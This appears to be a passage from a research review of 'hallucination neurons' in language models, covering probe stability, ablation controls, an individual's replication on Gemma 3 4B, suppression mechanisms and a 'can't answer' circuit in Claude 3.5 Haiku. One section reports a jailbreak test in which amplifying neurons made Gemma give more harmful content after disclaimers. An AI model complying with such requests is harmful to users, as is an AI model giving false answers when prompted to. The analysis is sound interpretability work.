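Three of the diagnostics concern the list of neurons that the probe selects. The table gives the results for Gemma, with a separate run of the probe on TriviaQA.

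| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average Jaccard overlap after resampling | Also among the top L2 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. This is good evidence that the lists are not unique. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variation, so many of the left-out neurons would be imperfect substitutes. The paper also gives no figure for randomly chosen neurons, and many of those might also correlate closely with at least one of the almost 350,000 others.

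To test stability, the researchers refitted the probe on five bootstrap samples. Each sample was drawn at random from the training set with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. For two lists of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six or seven neurons. That is far more than chance would produce, but about a third of each list changes.

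Cavus and colleagues treat anything below 0.7 as a warning, though they call their thresholds rules of thumb. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports almost the same overlap, 0.467, after refitting probes with different random seeds, and presents this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal. Both readings can be right, because the signal can be real even if the choice of individual neurons is partly arbitrary.

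A low overlap can hide a very stable signal. If ten nearly identical neurons carry it, each might appear in only a tenth of the lists even though every list contains one of them. When Faletto and Bien simulated a case like this, the near-copies of an important cause often ranked below weaker predictors that had no copies. They recommend counting how often the method selects at least one member of each correlated cluster. For the H-Neurons, this would show whether the method keeps selecting from the same clusters, even when it picks different neurons.

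The L2 comparison refits the probe with an L2 penalty and selects the same number of neurons by largest weight. These included only one of the ten TriviaQA neurons, two of the eight BioASQ neurons, and none of the four NQ-Open neurons. An L2 penalty spreads weight across a cluster of correlated neurons, so a neuron in a large cluster can get a small weight even when the cluster predicts errors well. The low overlap is therefore mostly another effect of correlation and adds little independent evidence against the original neurons.

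### Overlap between datasets and models

Another of the five diagnostics compares lists from different datasets and models. Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, its TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and its BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. Three neurons appeared on both Gemma's TriviaQA list and MedGemma's BioASQ list, but the two models are closely related, so this is weaker evidence than the same overlap between unrelated models would be. One of the three, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also on Gemma's BioASQ list. The researchers did not ablate this neuron alone, though it would be a natural one to test that way.

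The probes transferred between datasets better than the overlap between the neuron lists would suggest. A probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the two datasets' lists share no neurons. Different neurons must therefore carry related information. The cut-off between "true" and "false" transferred less well, and the BioASQ probe's yes-or-no classifications were no better than guessing on the other two datasets.

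All three datasets consist of short factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* covers five models and six domains: general knowledge, law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and finding vulnerabilities in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. Transfer between law and science was better, at about 0.7. Chen and colleagues found an even larger gap between the fields of a single citation. Their residual-stream probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained for, such as authors, and 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields.

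Some probes ranked answers in reverse when applied to a different domain. In Nemotron-4B, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, so it tended to give higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. The paper suggests that neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. A simpler explanation is possible because both tasks have only two labels. If the model's errors were mostly "yes" on code and mostly "no" on morality, a probe that merely detected "yes" would produce the same reversal.

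### An intervention that fits neither role

The remaining diagnostic compares interventions on the selected neurons with interventions on random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues switched the selected neurons off or doubled their activations, using 500 questions and five random seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and dataset | Selected neurons off | Unmodified | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
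|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Turning the neurons off lowered accuracy in both models, which counts against their being amplifiers of false answers. If they were suppressors, doubling their strength should have raised accuracy, but that also lowered it in both models. Perhaps the models work best with these neurons at their normal strength. The researchers did not test other abilities and acknowledge that they cannot rule out general damage to the models.

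The comparison with random neurons is also less favourable than the paper implies. On TriviaQA, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and switching off the selected ones lowered it by 2.4, a difference of about five questions in 500. On BioASQ, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a bigger change than the 0.9 points from switching off the selected ones. The paper reports effects beyond the random baseline, with *p*-values of <0.001 and 0.026. But these come from McNemar's test, which counts how many questions switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The researchers used it to compare the model with and without the selected neurons, so it doesn't test whether those neurons matter more than random ones.

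The selection also keeps weights of both signs, so the group may include neurons that are more active before true answers as well as those more active before false ones, and their effects could partly cancel. This is therefore not a direct test of the original H-Neurons, which all had positive weights.

How refusals were scored could explain why switching the neurons off lowered accuracy. The next table shows two invented outcomes for 500 questions, both of which match the accuracy reported for TriviaQA.

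| Outcome | True answers | False answers | Refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 248 | 240 | 12 | 49.6% |
| Neurons off, more refusals | 236 | 200 | 64 | 47.2% |
| Neurons off, more false answers | 236 | 252 | 12 | 47.2% |

Hallucination falls by a sixth if refusals increase, as it should if the neurons favour answering over abstaining, but rises if false answers increase. Accuracy alone can't show which happened, so the result doesn't refute the over-compliance account. But abstention explains only half of the pattern. Doubling neurons that favour answering should make refusals rarer and turn a few of them into correct guesses, yet accuracy also fell slightly when the neurons were doubled.

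Refusals may also have affected which neurons the probe selected. The researchers labelled a question "hallucinated" if the model declined to answer it all ten times, so the probe could have selected some neurons because they become active during refusals. Gao and colleagues avoided this by excluding refusals.

### Readable but not controllable

Vankadaru and colleagues studied both detection and control of hallucination in three medical models and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probes used neurons from a single layer. A probe on 500 random neurons from that layer came within 0.007 AUROC of the best probe in every model, and using the whole layer was worse. An L1 probe kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues found about 35 in the whole of Gemma-3-4B. The 50 most predictive neurons also changed almost completely between the prompt and the first generated token.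 Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry the signal redundantly.

However, the headline AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86 comes from pooling four question sets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B got 74% of the questions wrong in MedQA-USMLE, which is drawn from medical licensing exams, but only 5% in an automatically generated set about biomedical research. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising which set a question came from. The table compares the probes' results, including those within two sets of exam questions, with the AUROC of this shortcut, which can be calculated from the published error counts.

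| Model | Probe, all sets pooled | Shortcut: question set only | Probe, MedMCQA only | Probe, MedQA-USMLE only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

In Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, recognising which question set a question came from could account for nearly all of the pooled result, but Llama's probe clearly detects errors within each set. Pooling also weakens the evidence for a distributed signal, because a question's format probably affects many neurons, and a few hundred random ones would easily reveal it. Comparing selected and random neurons within one question set would be a better test.

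Vankadaru and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons control the outcome by changing activations at the best layer and measuring the effect on held-out questions. Changing the selected neurons moved the outcome by 1.2 percentage points on average, and changing random ones moved it by 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.96 points, so any advantage of the selected neurons was probably below one point. Stronger interventions did not help. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage after correction for multiple tests, but some had fewer than 50 hallucinated examples, so a real advantage in those could have gone undetected.

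This is good evidence against controlling these models through highly predictive neurons in one layer. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of amplifiers and suppressors, because a group chosen by CETT can contain both. The researchers also didn't test changes across many layers, the approach Gao and colleagues used.

In the factual accuracy experiments in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, which covered many layers, even tripling the activations changed the hallucination rate within a domain by less than 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues report the clearest positive result. They selected citation neurons by combining the elastic net with stability selection, which keeps only neurons that the elastic net selects repeatedly across random subsamples. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, suppressing these neurons made citations more accurate, while ablating random neurons did not. The more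 careful selection may have helped, but the task and the model were also different.

### An individual's replication

*We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, an essay by Nguyen, describes a replication on Gemma 3 4B. It is not a research paper, but Nguyen also published detailed results, and the work includes a control that Gao and colleagues did not describe.

The probe selected 38 neurons and classified 76.5% of new TriviaQA examples correctly, almost the same as in the original study. Nguyen then scaled the neurons on FaithEval, the test with fabricated passages. According to *Week 2*, one of Nguyen's progress reports, compliance rose from 64.2% with the neurons off to 70.5% with their activations tripled. When Nguyen scaled eight sets of random neurons instead, compliance stayed at about 66%. This makes it much more likely that the effect on compliance depends on which neurons are scaled.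 A stricter control would also match the size of the neurons' outputs.

The most heavily weighted neuron is much less important than its weight suggests. On its own it had an AUROC of 0.590, while another neuron reached 0.703. The figures in *Neuron 4288*, Nguyen's page about it, show that the neuron is absent from the probe under stricter L1 penalties, ranks first at the standard setting, and falls to fifth and then eleventh as the penalty loosens. The essay instead says that it vanishes when the penalty loosens. Nguyen attributes the mismatch between weight and importance to L1 choosing one member of a correlated group, but that explanation is uncertain because the neuron's highest correlation with any other was only 0.492.

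The count of 38 hallucination neurons also depends partly on the probe's penalty. Loosening the penalty from its standard setting increased the number of positively weighted neurons from 38 to 219 and raised accuracy from 76.5% to 80.5%.

Only 138 of the 1,000 FaithEval questions changed outcome at any scaling factor. The model always followed the passage on 600 of the others and never did on 262. Nguyen calls the 138 a swing group. About two-thirds of them moved from resisting the passage to following it, and just under a quarter moved the other way. The neurons may still have affected the other 86%, because scaling them can shrink an answer's lead without changing the answer, as removing neuron A did with Sydney's lead. Measuring the difference in log-probability on every question would show whether the effect is general.

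### When the scoring creates the effect

In one of Nguyen's results, a scoring error made Gemma appear to resist false passages under strong amplification. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a summary of the replication, traces the error to a mismatch between the prompt, which asked for the exact text of an answer, and the scoring program, which searched for the letter of a multiple-choice option. As the scaling factor rose to 3, the number of answers the program couldn't parse grew from 9 to 150, and it counted them as non-compliance. Matching the text instead recovered 140 of the 150 and raised measured compliance from 63.6% to 72.1%. Nguyen applied this correction only at the highest factor, so the full curve remains uncertain.

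A limit on response length can also distort the results. *Week 2* notes that Gao and colleagues stopped responses in their jailbreak test after 256 tokens. In Nguyen's replication, Gemma often wrote a long disclaimer before giving harmful content, so a short limit made some harmful responses look safe. Amplifying the neurons shortened the disclaimers. Between factors of 0 and 3, the share of responses judged harmful rose by 6.2 points with the short limit and by 3.0 points with a limit of 5,000 tokens, though the confidence interval for the smaller increase included zero. Regrading the same responses later showed a clear increase under one set of grading instructions and an uncertain one under another.

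Response length can also distort detection. When Nguyen measured the 38 neurons over whole responses, 36 of them tracked length more strongly than truth. Measuring only the answer tokens reduces this problem, but a probe should still have to beat a prediction based on length alone.

### A checklist for a claimed group

- Refit the selection on resampled questions and with several penalties. Report how often each neuron appears, and how often each correlated cluster does.
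- Test detection within each dataset, against many random groups of the same size and against shortcuts such as response length.
- Estimate the direction of each neuron's effect before putting it in a group, and keep amplifiers and suppressors apart.
- Turn the group both down and up. A consistent role should produce opposite changes in the hallucination advantage.
- Compare the selected neurons directly with random neurons from the same layers with similar output sizes, and with their close correlates. Test the difference between the groups, not just the change from the unmodified model.
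- Count true answers, false answers, refusals and unreadable responses separately, and read a sample of each.
- Check accuracy on ordinary questions and unrelated tasks.
- Repeat the selection and the intervention on another dataset and an unrelated model.

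## Whether suppression works like an immune system or acts on any confident answer

Researchers have compared several AI safeguards to immune systems, but nobody seems to have published the comparison for neurons that suppress hallucinations. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) models security for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, on the layers of biological immunity. As a counterpart to immune memory, the agents share "vaccines" against attacks. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) compares a filter that quarantines suspicious training data to an immune response. When the filter is too strict, it also removes clean data, much as an autoimmune disorder damages the body's own cells.

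Nobody designed suppressor neurons. They developed alongside the amplifiers they oppose, as training rewarded the whole network for predicting text. This training could have produced a defence against false answers or a cruder mechanism that suppresses any answer the model is very confident in, since either could improve predictions. The two possibilities imply different results, which researchers can test.

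### Four tests for an immune response

An immune system protects the body, so removing the suppressors should make false answers more likely:

protection = *L*(suppressors) − *L*(base)

*L* is the hallucination advantage and the brackets name the removed neurons, as in the interaction score. In the Sydney example, removing neuron B raises *L* from 1.0 to 1.5, so B's protection is 0.5. The random controls and accuracy checks described earlier apply here too.

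An immune system also leaves healthy cells mostly alone. Measuring this selectivity takes two sets of questions, one where the model's favourite answer is false and one where it is true. For each question, researchers measure how much the suppressors reduce the favourite's lead over its closest rival:

selectivity = average reduction for false favourites − average reduction for true favourites

A mechanism might act more strongly on confident answers whether or not they are true, so the answers in the two sets should have equally large leads when the suppressors are off. B reduces Sydney's lead over Canberra from 1.5 to 1.0. Suppose Sydney also leads by 1.5 on the question about the 2000 Olympics, where it is the right answer. B's selectivity is zero if it reduces that lead by 0.5 too, and 0.4 if it reduces the lead by only 0.1.

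An immune response grows when a pathogen appears. A suppressor is reactive in the same way if it responds to the amplifiers' output, and not just to something in the question. To test this, researchers can scale the amplifiers' output from zero to double its normal size, hold the normalisation divisors fixed, and record the suppressors' contribution. If suppressor B subtracts 0.2 from Sydney's lead when amplifier A is off, 0.5 when A is normal and 0.8 when A is doubled, B is reactive.

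An immune system can recognise threats it has never encountered. To test whether suppressors generalise in a similar way, researchers can select them using one kind of falsehood, such as wrong capitals, and measure how well they protect against others, such as wrong dates or false premises. They can then compare this with the protection from suppressors selected using those other falsehoods to see how much carries over.

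Three of these tests can't distinguish an immune response from suppression of any confident answer. A component that removes a third of the leading answer's lead, whatever the answer is, would pass all three. It would cut Sydney's lead over Canberra from 1.5 to 1.0, so removing it would make the false answer more likely. It would also respond to the amplifiers, because they enlarge the lead, and it would work on every subject. Only the selectivity test would show that it suppresses true answers in the same way.

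### Neurons that suppress a class of words

Gurnee and colleagues found suppression neurons by examining the weights of five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared every neuron's output vector with every token's unembedding vector. Most output vectors have little similarity to any particular token's unembedding vector, but a suppression neuron's output vector points strongly away from those of a group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.

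Neurons that promote a group of tokens become increasingly common from about halfway through the network, then the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons at the very end. The same pattern appeared in five models from Pythia, an open family for research, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A final check on a nearly finished answer would also sit at the end of the network.

The neurons' activity fits an immune response less well. A neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain. Many promoting and suppressing neurons would then each contribute a noisy estimate, and combining these would give a more reliable probability. A year-suppressing neuron also can't correct a wrong year, because it suppresses the right year just as much.

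Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether removing suppression neurons makes false answers more common. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tested the removal of universal neurons, a larger class that includes many of them. Universal neurons respond to the same inputs in models that started from different random weights. Gurnee and colleagues put 1–5% of neurons in this class, and almost all of those in later layers promote or suppress a group of tokens. The 2025 study found that universal neurons appear early in training and are very stable, especially in later layers. Setting them to zero changed the model's predictions, while zeroing all the other neurons had very little effect. But the study zeroed promoting and suppressing neurons together, so it doesn't show what the suppressors contribute.

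*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes ten of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last feedforward layer as suppressing wrong candidates. Setting these ten to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.3%. Zeroing five other neurons with more than twice the combined output raised it by only 0.2%. The ten suppressors therefore improve predictions on average, but they could still suppress many right answers, as long as they suppress wrong ones more.

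Balogh's results suggest that the layer as a whole lowers the probability of many right tokens. Seven other neurons in the layer tend to be active when the text is predictable. When none of the seven was active, the layer raised the right token's probability by 18.7 percentage points on average. When all seven were active, which happened on 38% of tokens, the layer lowered it by 2.0 points.

In another experiment, Balogh took 20 factual prompts and found the 20 neurons in this layer with the highest attribution scores for each right answer. Removing those neurons raised the answer's probability by 8.0 points on average, rather than lowering it as might be expected from their scores. According to Balogh, the neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", which holds back facts that attention heads have already retrieved.

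### Neurons that lower confidence in general

Entropy neurons lower confidence by shrinking the differences between logits. Gurnee and colleagues identified one in GPT-2 Medium because its weights were unusually large for a neuron with so little direct effect. They also found a neuron that makes the model more confident and has a nearly opposite output vector.

Stolfo and colleagues tested an entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, 11.2378, on ordinary text. They prevented it from rising above its average activation and measured the change in loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently expected "otherapy" after "Mes", but the text continued differently.

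Arithmetic alone can produce this apparent selectivity. Suppose a model gives a probability of 99% to one of two answers, and an entropy neuron shrinks the difference between their logits by a tenth, from 4.60 to 4.14. The favoured answer's probability falls to 98.4%. The loss rises by 0.006 if that answer is true and falls by 0.45 if it is false, even though the neuron reduces the logit difference by 0.46 in both cases. A selectivity test therefore has to compare changes in the logit difference instead of changes in loss.

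To find out what activates the neuron, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. Induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences, make the model very confident during the second copy, and the neuron became more active there. Capping its activation at the average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, meaning the probabilities became much more concentrated on a few tokens. Disabling one induction head made the neuron considerably less active, and disabling three brought it close to its level during the first copy.

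The neuron is therefore reactive, but not to falsehood, since the confident prediction is usually right when a text repeats itself word for word.

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports a more specific effect in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Ablating entropy neurons changed how often the models answered from the context instead of from memory, by an amount in the top 1% of the control results. The study concludes that entropy neurons inhibit copying from context. Whether this suppresses false or true answers depends on whether the context or the model's memory is right. The result also suggests that these neurons do more than rescale the logits, because rescaling alone never changes which answer scores highest.

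Stolfo and colleagues discovered another kind of confidence-regulating neuron, the token-frequency neuron, which raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. One of these, neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The model tends to overpredict common tokens, so the neuron brings the model's output closer to the real frequencies. It also makes the model less confident and increases the loss when the model is right.

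Such a neuron could easily look like a truth detector. Suppose Sydney appears five times as often as Canberra in the training text, and the neuron lowers each logit by 0.2 times the logarithm of the token's frequency. It then reduces Sydney's lead over Canberra by 0.32 (0.2 × ln 5), so it acts as a suppressor on the question about the capital. On the question about the Olympics, where Sydney is the right answer, it lowers Sydney's logit relative to that of every rarer city. A test set full of familiar but wrong answers would show only the first effect.

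### Attention heads that suppress repeated words

Some attention heads also act as suppressors. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains most of the behavior of one such head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. L10H7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction.

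McDougall and colleagues confirmed this from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, predicting a token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9% of its effect on predictions across ordinary web text.

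Copy suppression is reactive in GPT-2 Small. In the sentences about Alice and Bob, L10H7 and a later head, L11H10, attend more to the right name when other heads promote it. Disabling the promoting heads therefore weakened the suppression, as in Erramilli's experiment. The weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair, in which later components change their output to offset an ablation. Removing L10H7 also often makes L11H10 suppress more, so a protection test that removes only one of them could underestimate their combined effect.

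The head suppresses a token that the model already predicts and that appears earlier in the text, whether or not the token is correct. If a question wrongly describes Sydney as the capital, the head could lower Sydney's logit and help the model avoid the error. If the question doesn't mention Sydney, the head has no earlier Sydney token to attend to. And if an accurate passage names Canberra as the capital, the head could suppress the right answer.

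L10H7 also reduces the model's overconfidence more than any other head. (One sentence in the appendix states that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but the measurements imply that removing it would make the model more overconfident.) McDougall and colleagues didn't know whether heads like this develop to reduce overconfidence or to correct crude copying by other heads. They suggested examining models partway through training to see whether suppression appears alongside copying.

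*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports such evidence from three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers looked for the head in each model that did most to suppress a repeated name when the other name was right. Replacing that head's output with its average weakened the model's preference for the right name, so the head is protective in this narrow task. Tracing the same heads back through training showed that suppression developed after the harmful copying. This order fits the idea that suppression develops as a correction to copying, but doesn't prove it.

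However, a suppressor may not need to detect what it opposes. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models that learned to sort lists and also developed copy suppression. The suppressing head worked in parallel with the copying head, so it could not receive that head's output. The two heads attended to the same tokens but had opposite effects, and the suppressing head slightly adjusted the copying head's contribution.

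### Erasure and self-repair in later layers

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that whole feedforward layers can act as suppressors. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts about facts it could recall, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. Late feedforward layers often lowered the logit of the model's top answer, which the paper calls erasure. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, the feedforward layers lowered its logit less, and another attention layer often raised it more. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

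Erasure can look like repair even if no component detects the damage. Suppose neuron A adds 0.7 to Sydney's lead, and a later layer removes 40% of whatever A adds, or 0.28. Ablating A eliminates both the 0.7 and the 0.28 erasure, so the lead falls by only 0.42. A researcher who expected a fall of 0.7 might conclude that another component had compensated for the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues' results are good evidence of reactivity. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's contribution explained 92% of the variation in how later layers responded. But these were facts the model could recall correctly, so erasure was acting on true answers. The experiment did not measure whether erasure acts more strongly on false answers with the same lead, but it clearly isn't limited to false answers.

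In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible for self-repair. They ablated attention heads while several models processed ordinary text, then measured how each last-layer neuron's effect on the correct next token changed. A few neurons did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the ablation.

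The neurons involved varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested. This counts against the idea that a single group of neurons counteracts every kind of error. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the neurons involved may be suppression neurons, each responding to its own group of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda also doubt that models have learned to repair themselves. Changes in the normalisation divisor, which follow mathematically from the ablation, accounted for up to about 30% of the self-repair. Many other cases could also be side effects of putting a model into a state that does not occur in normal use.

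*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reaction without ablation. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly reversed the output of the layer just before them. This reversal was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, whereas McGrath and colleagues found erasure in late layers. The reversal developed during pre-training and was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the GPT-2 results above.

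Patrawala and colleagues checked that the later layer was responding to the earlier one by changing how much of the earlier layer's output it received. The later layer opposed the output more strongly when it was doubled and less when it was reduced, in a nearly linear relationship. It cancelled some parts of the output almost completely but strengthened others by about half.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer promotes several possibilities, and the next layer uses more context to suppress the unsuitable ones. This mechanism is the closest to an immune response, but they did not test it. The reversals were most common on line breaks, numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context. None of the experiments concerned false answers. Researchers could extend them by comparing how much of a layer's output the next layer cancels when that output favours a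 false answer and when it favours a true one with equal confidence.

### Suppressing a true answer on instruction

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the suppression of correct answers. They told Llama 2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully without using a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word might be the right answer, "California", or a wrong one, such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one, and often made the model give a false answer.

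To find which parts of the 7-billion-parameter model caused the suppression, the researchers divided it into 1,057 parts: 1,024 attention heads, 32 feedforward layers and the initial representation of the last token. They then took each part's output from a prompt that forbade the right answer and inserted it into the model's run on a matching prompt that forbade a wrong one. The 35 parts with the strongest effects, 28 heads and seven feedforward layers, were together enough to reproduce the full suppression. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, it took 36 and 34 parts.

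The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the remaining heads. They attended to it more when it was also the right answer, so they seem to respond both to the instruction and to the answer the model would otherwise give. But the heads varied widely, and the researchers could not fully explain even one head's attention pattern.

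Some of the heads also suppressed words that were not forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. When the researchers changed the description at the start of the prompt from "an obedient assistant" to "an obedient assistant from California", that probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the strongest suppressor head's original output returned "California" to first place, at 37.3%. In the immune analogy, this was an autoimmune reaction, because the heads suppressed a true answer and a false one ranked first.

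Similar suppression can also help a model answer correctly. Adding "not" to a question usually makes the original answer wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five attention heads in Gemma 3 12B that help suppress the original answer. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the question without "not" shifted the balance back towards the original answer by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random heads from matching layers. The contrast was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter version, at 29.5% against 12.0%. Suppressing the original answer improves accuracy here because the negation has made that answer wrong, so the heads may not be detecting false answers.

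Lowering an answer's logit also doesn't remove the answer from the model's internal activity. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) considers a model that has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model has to represent the forbidden idea to avoid it. The study's central hypothesis is that suppression often preserves this representation and sometimes strengthens it, even when the word never appears. An immune system, by contrast, usually destroys or removes a pathogen. If a false answer stays active inside the model, later components could still use it.

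### Which tests the mechanisms pass

The table applies the four tests to each mechanism. "Not tested" means that none of the experiments above measured it.

| Mechanism | Component | Protection | Selectivity | Reactivity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression neurons | Neurons | Not tested on false answers | Doubtful, since they are more active when their class of token is right | Not tested | Each covers one class of tokens |
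| Entropy neurons | Neurons | Partial: they soften confident errors but seldom change the top answer | None shown, and they are active when repeated text makes the model confidently right | Yes, to induction heads | Broad effect on confidence, but not tested on new falsehoods |
| Token-frequency neurons | Neurons | Not tested on false answers | Depends on word frequency, not truth | Not tested | Not tested |
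| Copy suppression | Attention heads | Yes, for repeated names | Depends on repetition, not truth | Yes in GPT-2 Small, no in the sorting models | Covers most words, but only if they are already in the text |
| Late-layer erasure | Feedforward layers and their neurons | Not tested on false answers | Acts on true answers, with no matched comparison | Yes | The neurons vary between texts |
| Reversal by the next layer | Whole layers | Not tested | Not tested for truth | Yes | Affects nearly all tokens, but not tested on falsehoods |
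| Forbidden-word suppression | Attention heads and feedforward layers | No, it can cause false answers | Follows the prompt, not truth | Probably, judging by attention | Covers many forbidden words, but sometimes attacks others |

None of these studies compared true and false answers matched for confidence, which is the most important test. Jiang and colleagues' resisting heads pass the protection test in hallucination itself, but whether they selectively suppress false answers is also unknown.

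There is good reason to expect training to produce a brake on confidence, even in a model that doesn't represent which of its answers are false. In the example with a 99% favourite, shrinking the lead by a tenth raises the loss by 0.006 when the favourite is true and lowers it by 0.45 when it is false. The brake therefore improves predictions on average if more than about 1.3% of such favourites are false. A well-calibrated model would be wrong about 1% of the time, so even slight overconfidence would make the brake worthwhile.

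However, models do seem to contain the information that a more selective defence would need. Probes can often predict from neuron activity whether an answer is false, and later layers could use the same activity. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports that even the neurons that predict errors differ between question sets, so such a defence would probably consist of many specialised parts. The H-Neurons of Gao and colleagues had broader effects, but nobody has shown that a group of suppressors has similarly broad effects.

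*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) offers indirect evidence that correcting confident errors takes more than lowering the model's confidence. Intervening on attention heads that contribute to these errors improved both accuracy and calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) in Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions. Shrinking every logit by the same factor can improve calibration but never accuracy, so the heads must affect which answer the model ranks first. However, the researchers supplied the correction from outside, so the result doesn't show that the model has its own suppressors that do this.

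A suppressor could also be selective without detecting whether a particular answer is false. It might respond to missing knowledge, as a default "can't answer" circuit would, and so act mostly on guesses. The matched questions could distinguish this from a suppressor that acts on any confident answer only if they covered both very familiar subjects and ones unfamiliar to the model.

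## Inhibition that responds to missing knowledge

A mechanism that makes a model decline whenever it lacks the relevant knowledge would make false answers less likely relative to abstention, but not relative to the true answer. The best-known evidence for such a mechanism concerns features rather than neurons and comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

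### The default "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a substitute network that approximates Haiku's feedforward neurons with 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which maps how the active features raise or lower one another's activation and the next token's logit. The graph describes the substitute network, so they tested its predictions by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

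The researchers began with Michael Batkin, a name Haiku does not recognise. Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sports push towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes more strongly towards "I apologize". Features active in almost any chat with a user directly activate the "can't answer" group, which suggests it is on by default. "Unknown name" features activate it further. The "unknown name" features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since they respond to the name's tokens and to a general feature for first names.

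When a question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, which is on by default, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

### A familiar name with a missing fact

The same inhibition can also allow a false answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson.

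Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the "can't answer" features add 4 to the logit of a refusal unless something inhibits them.

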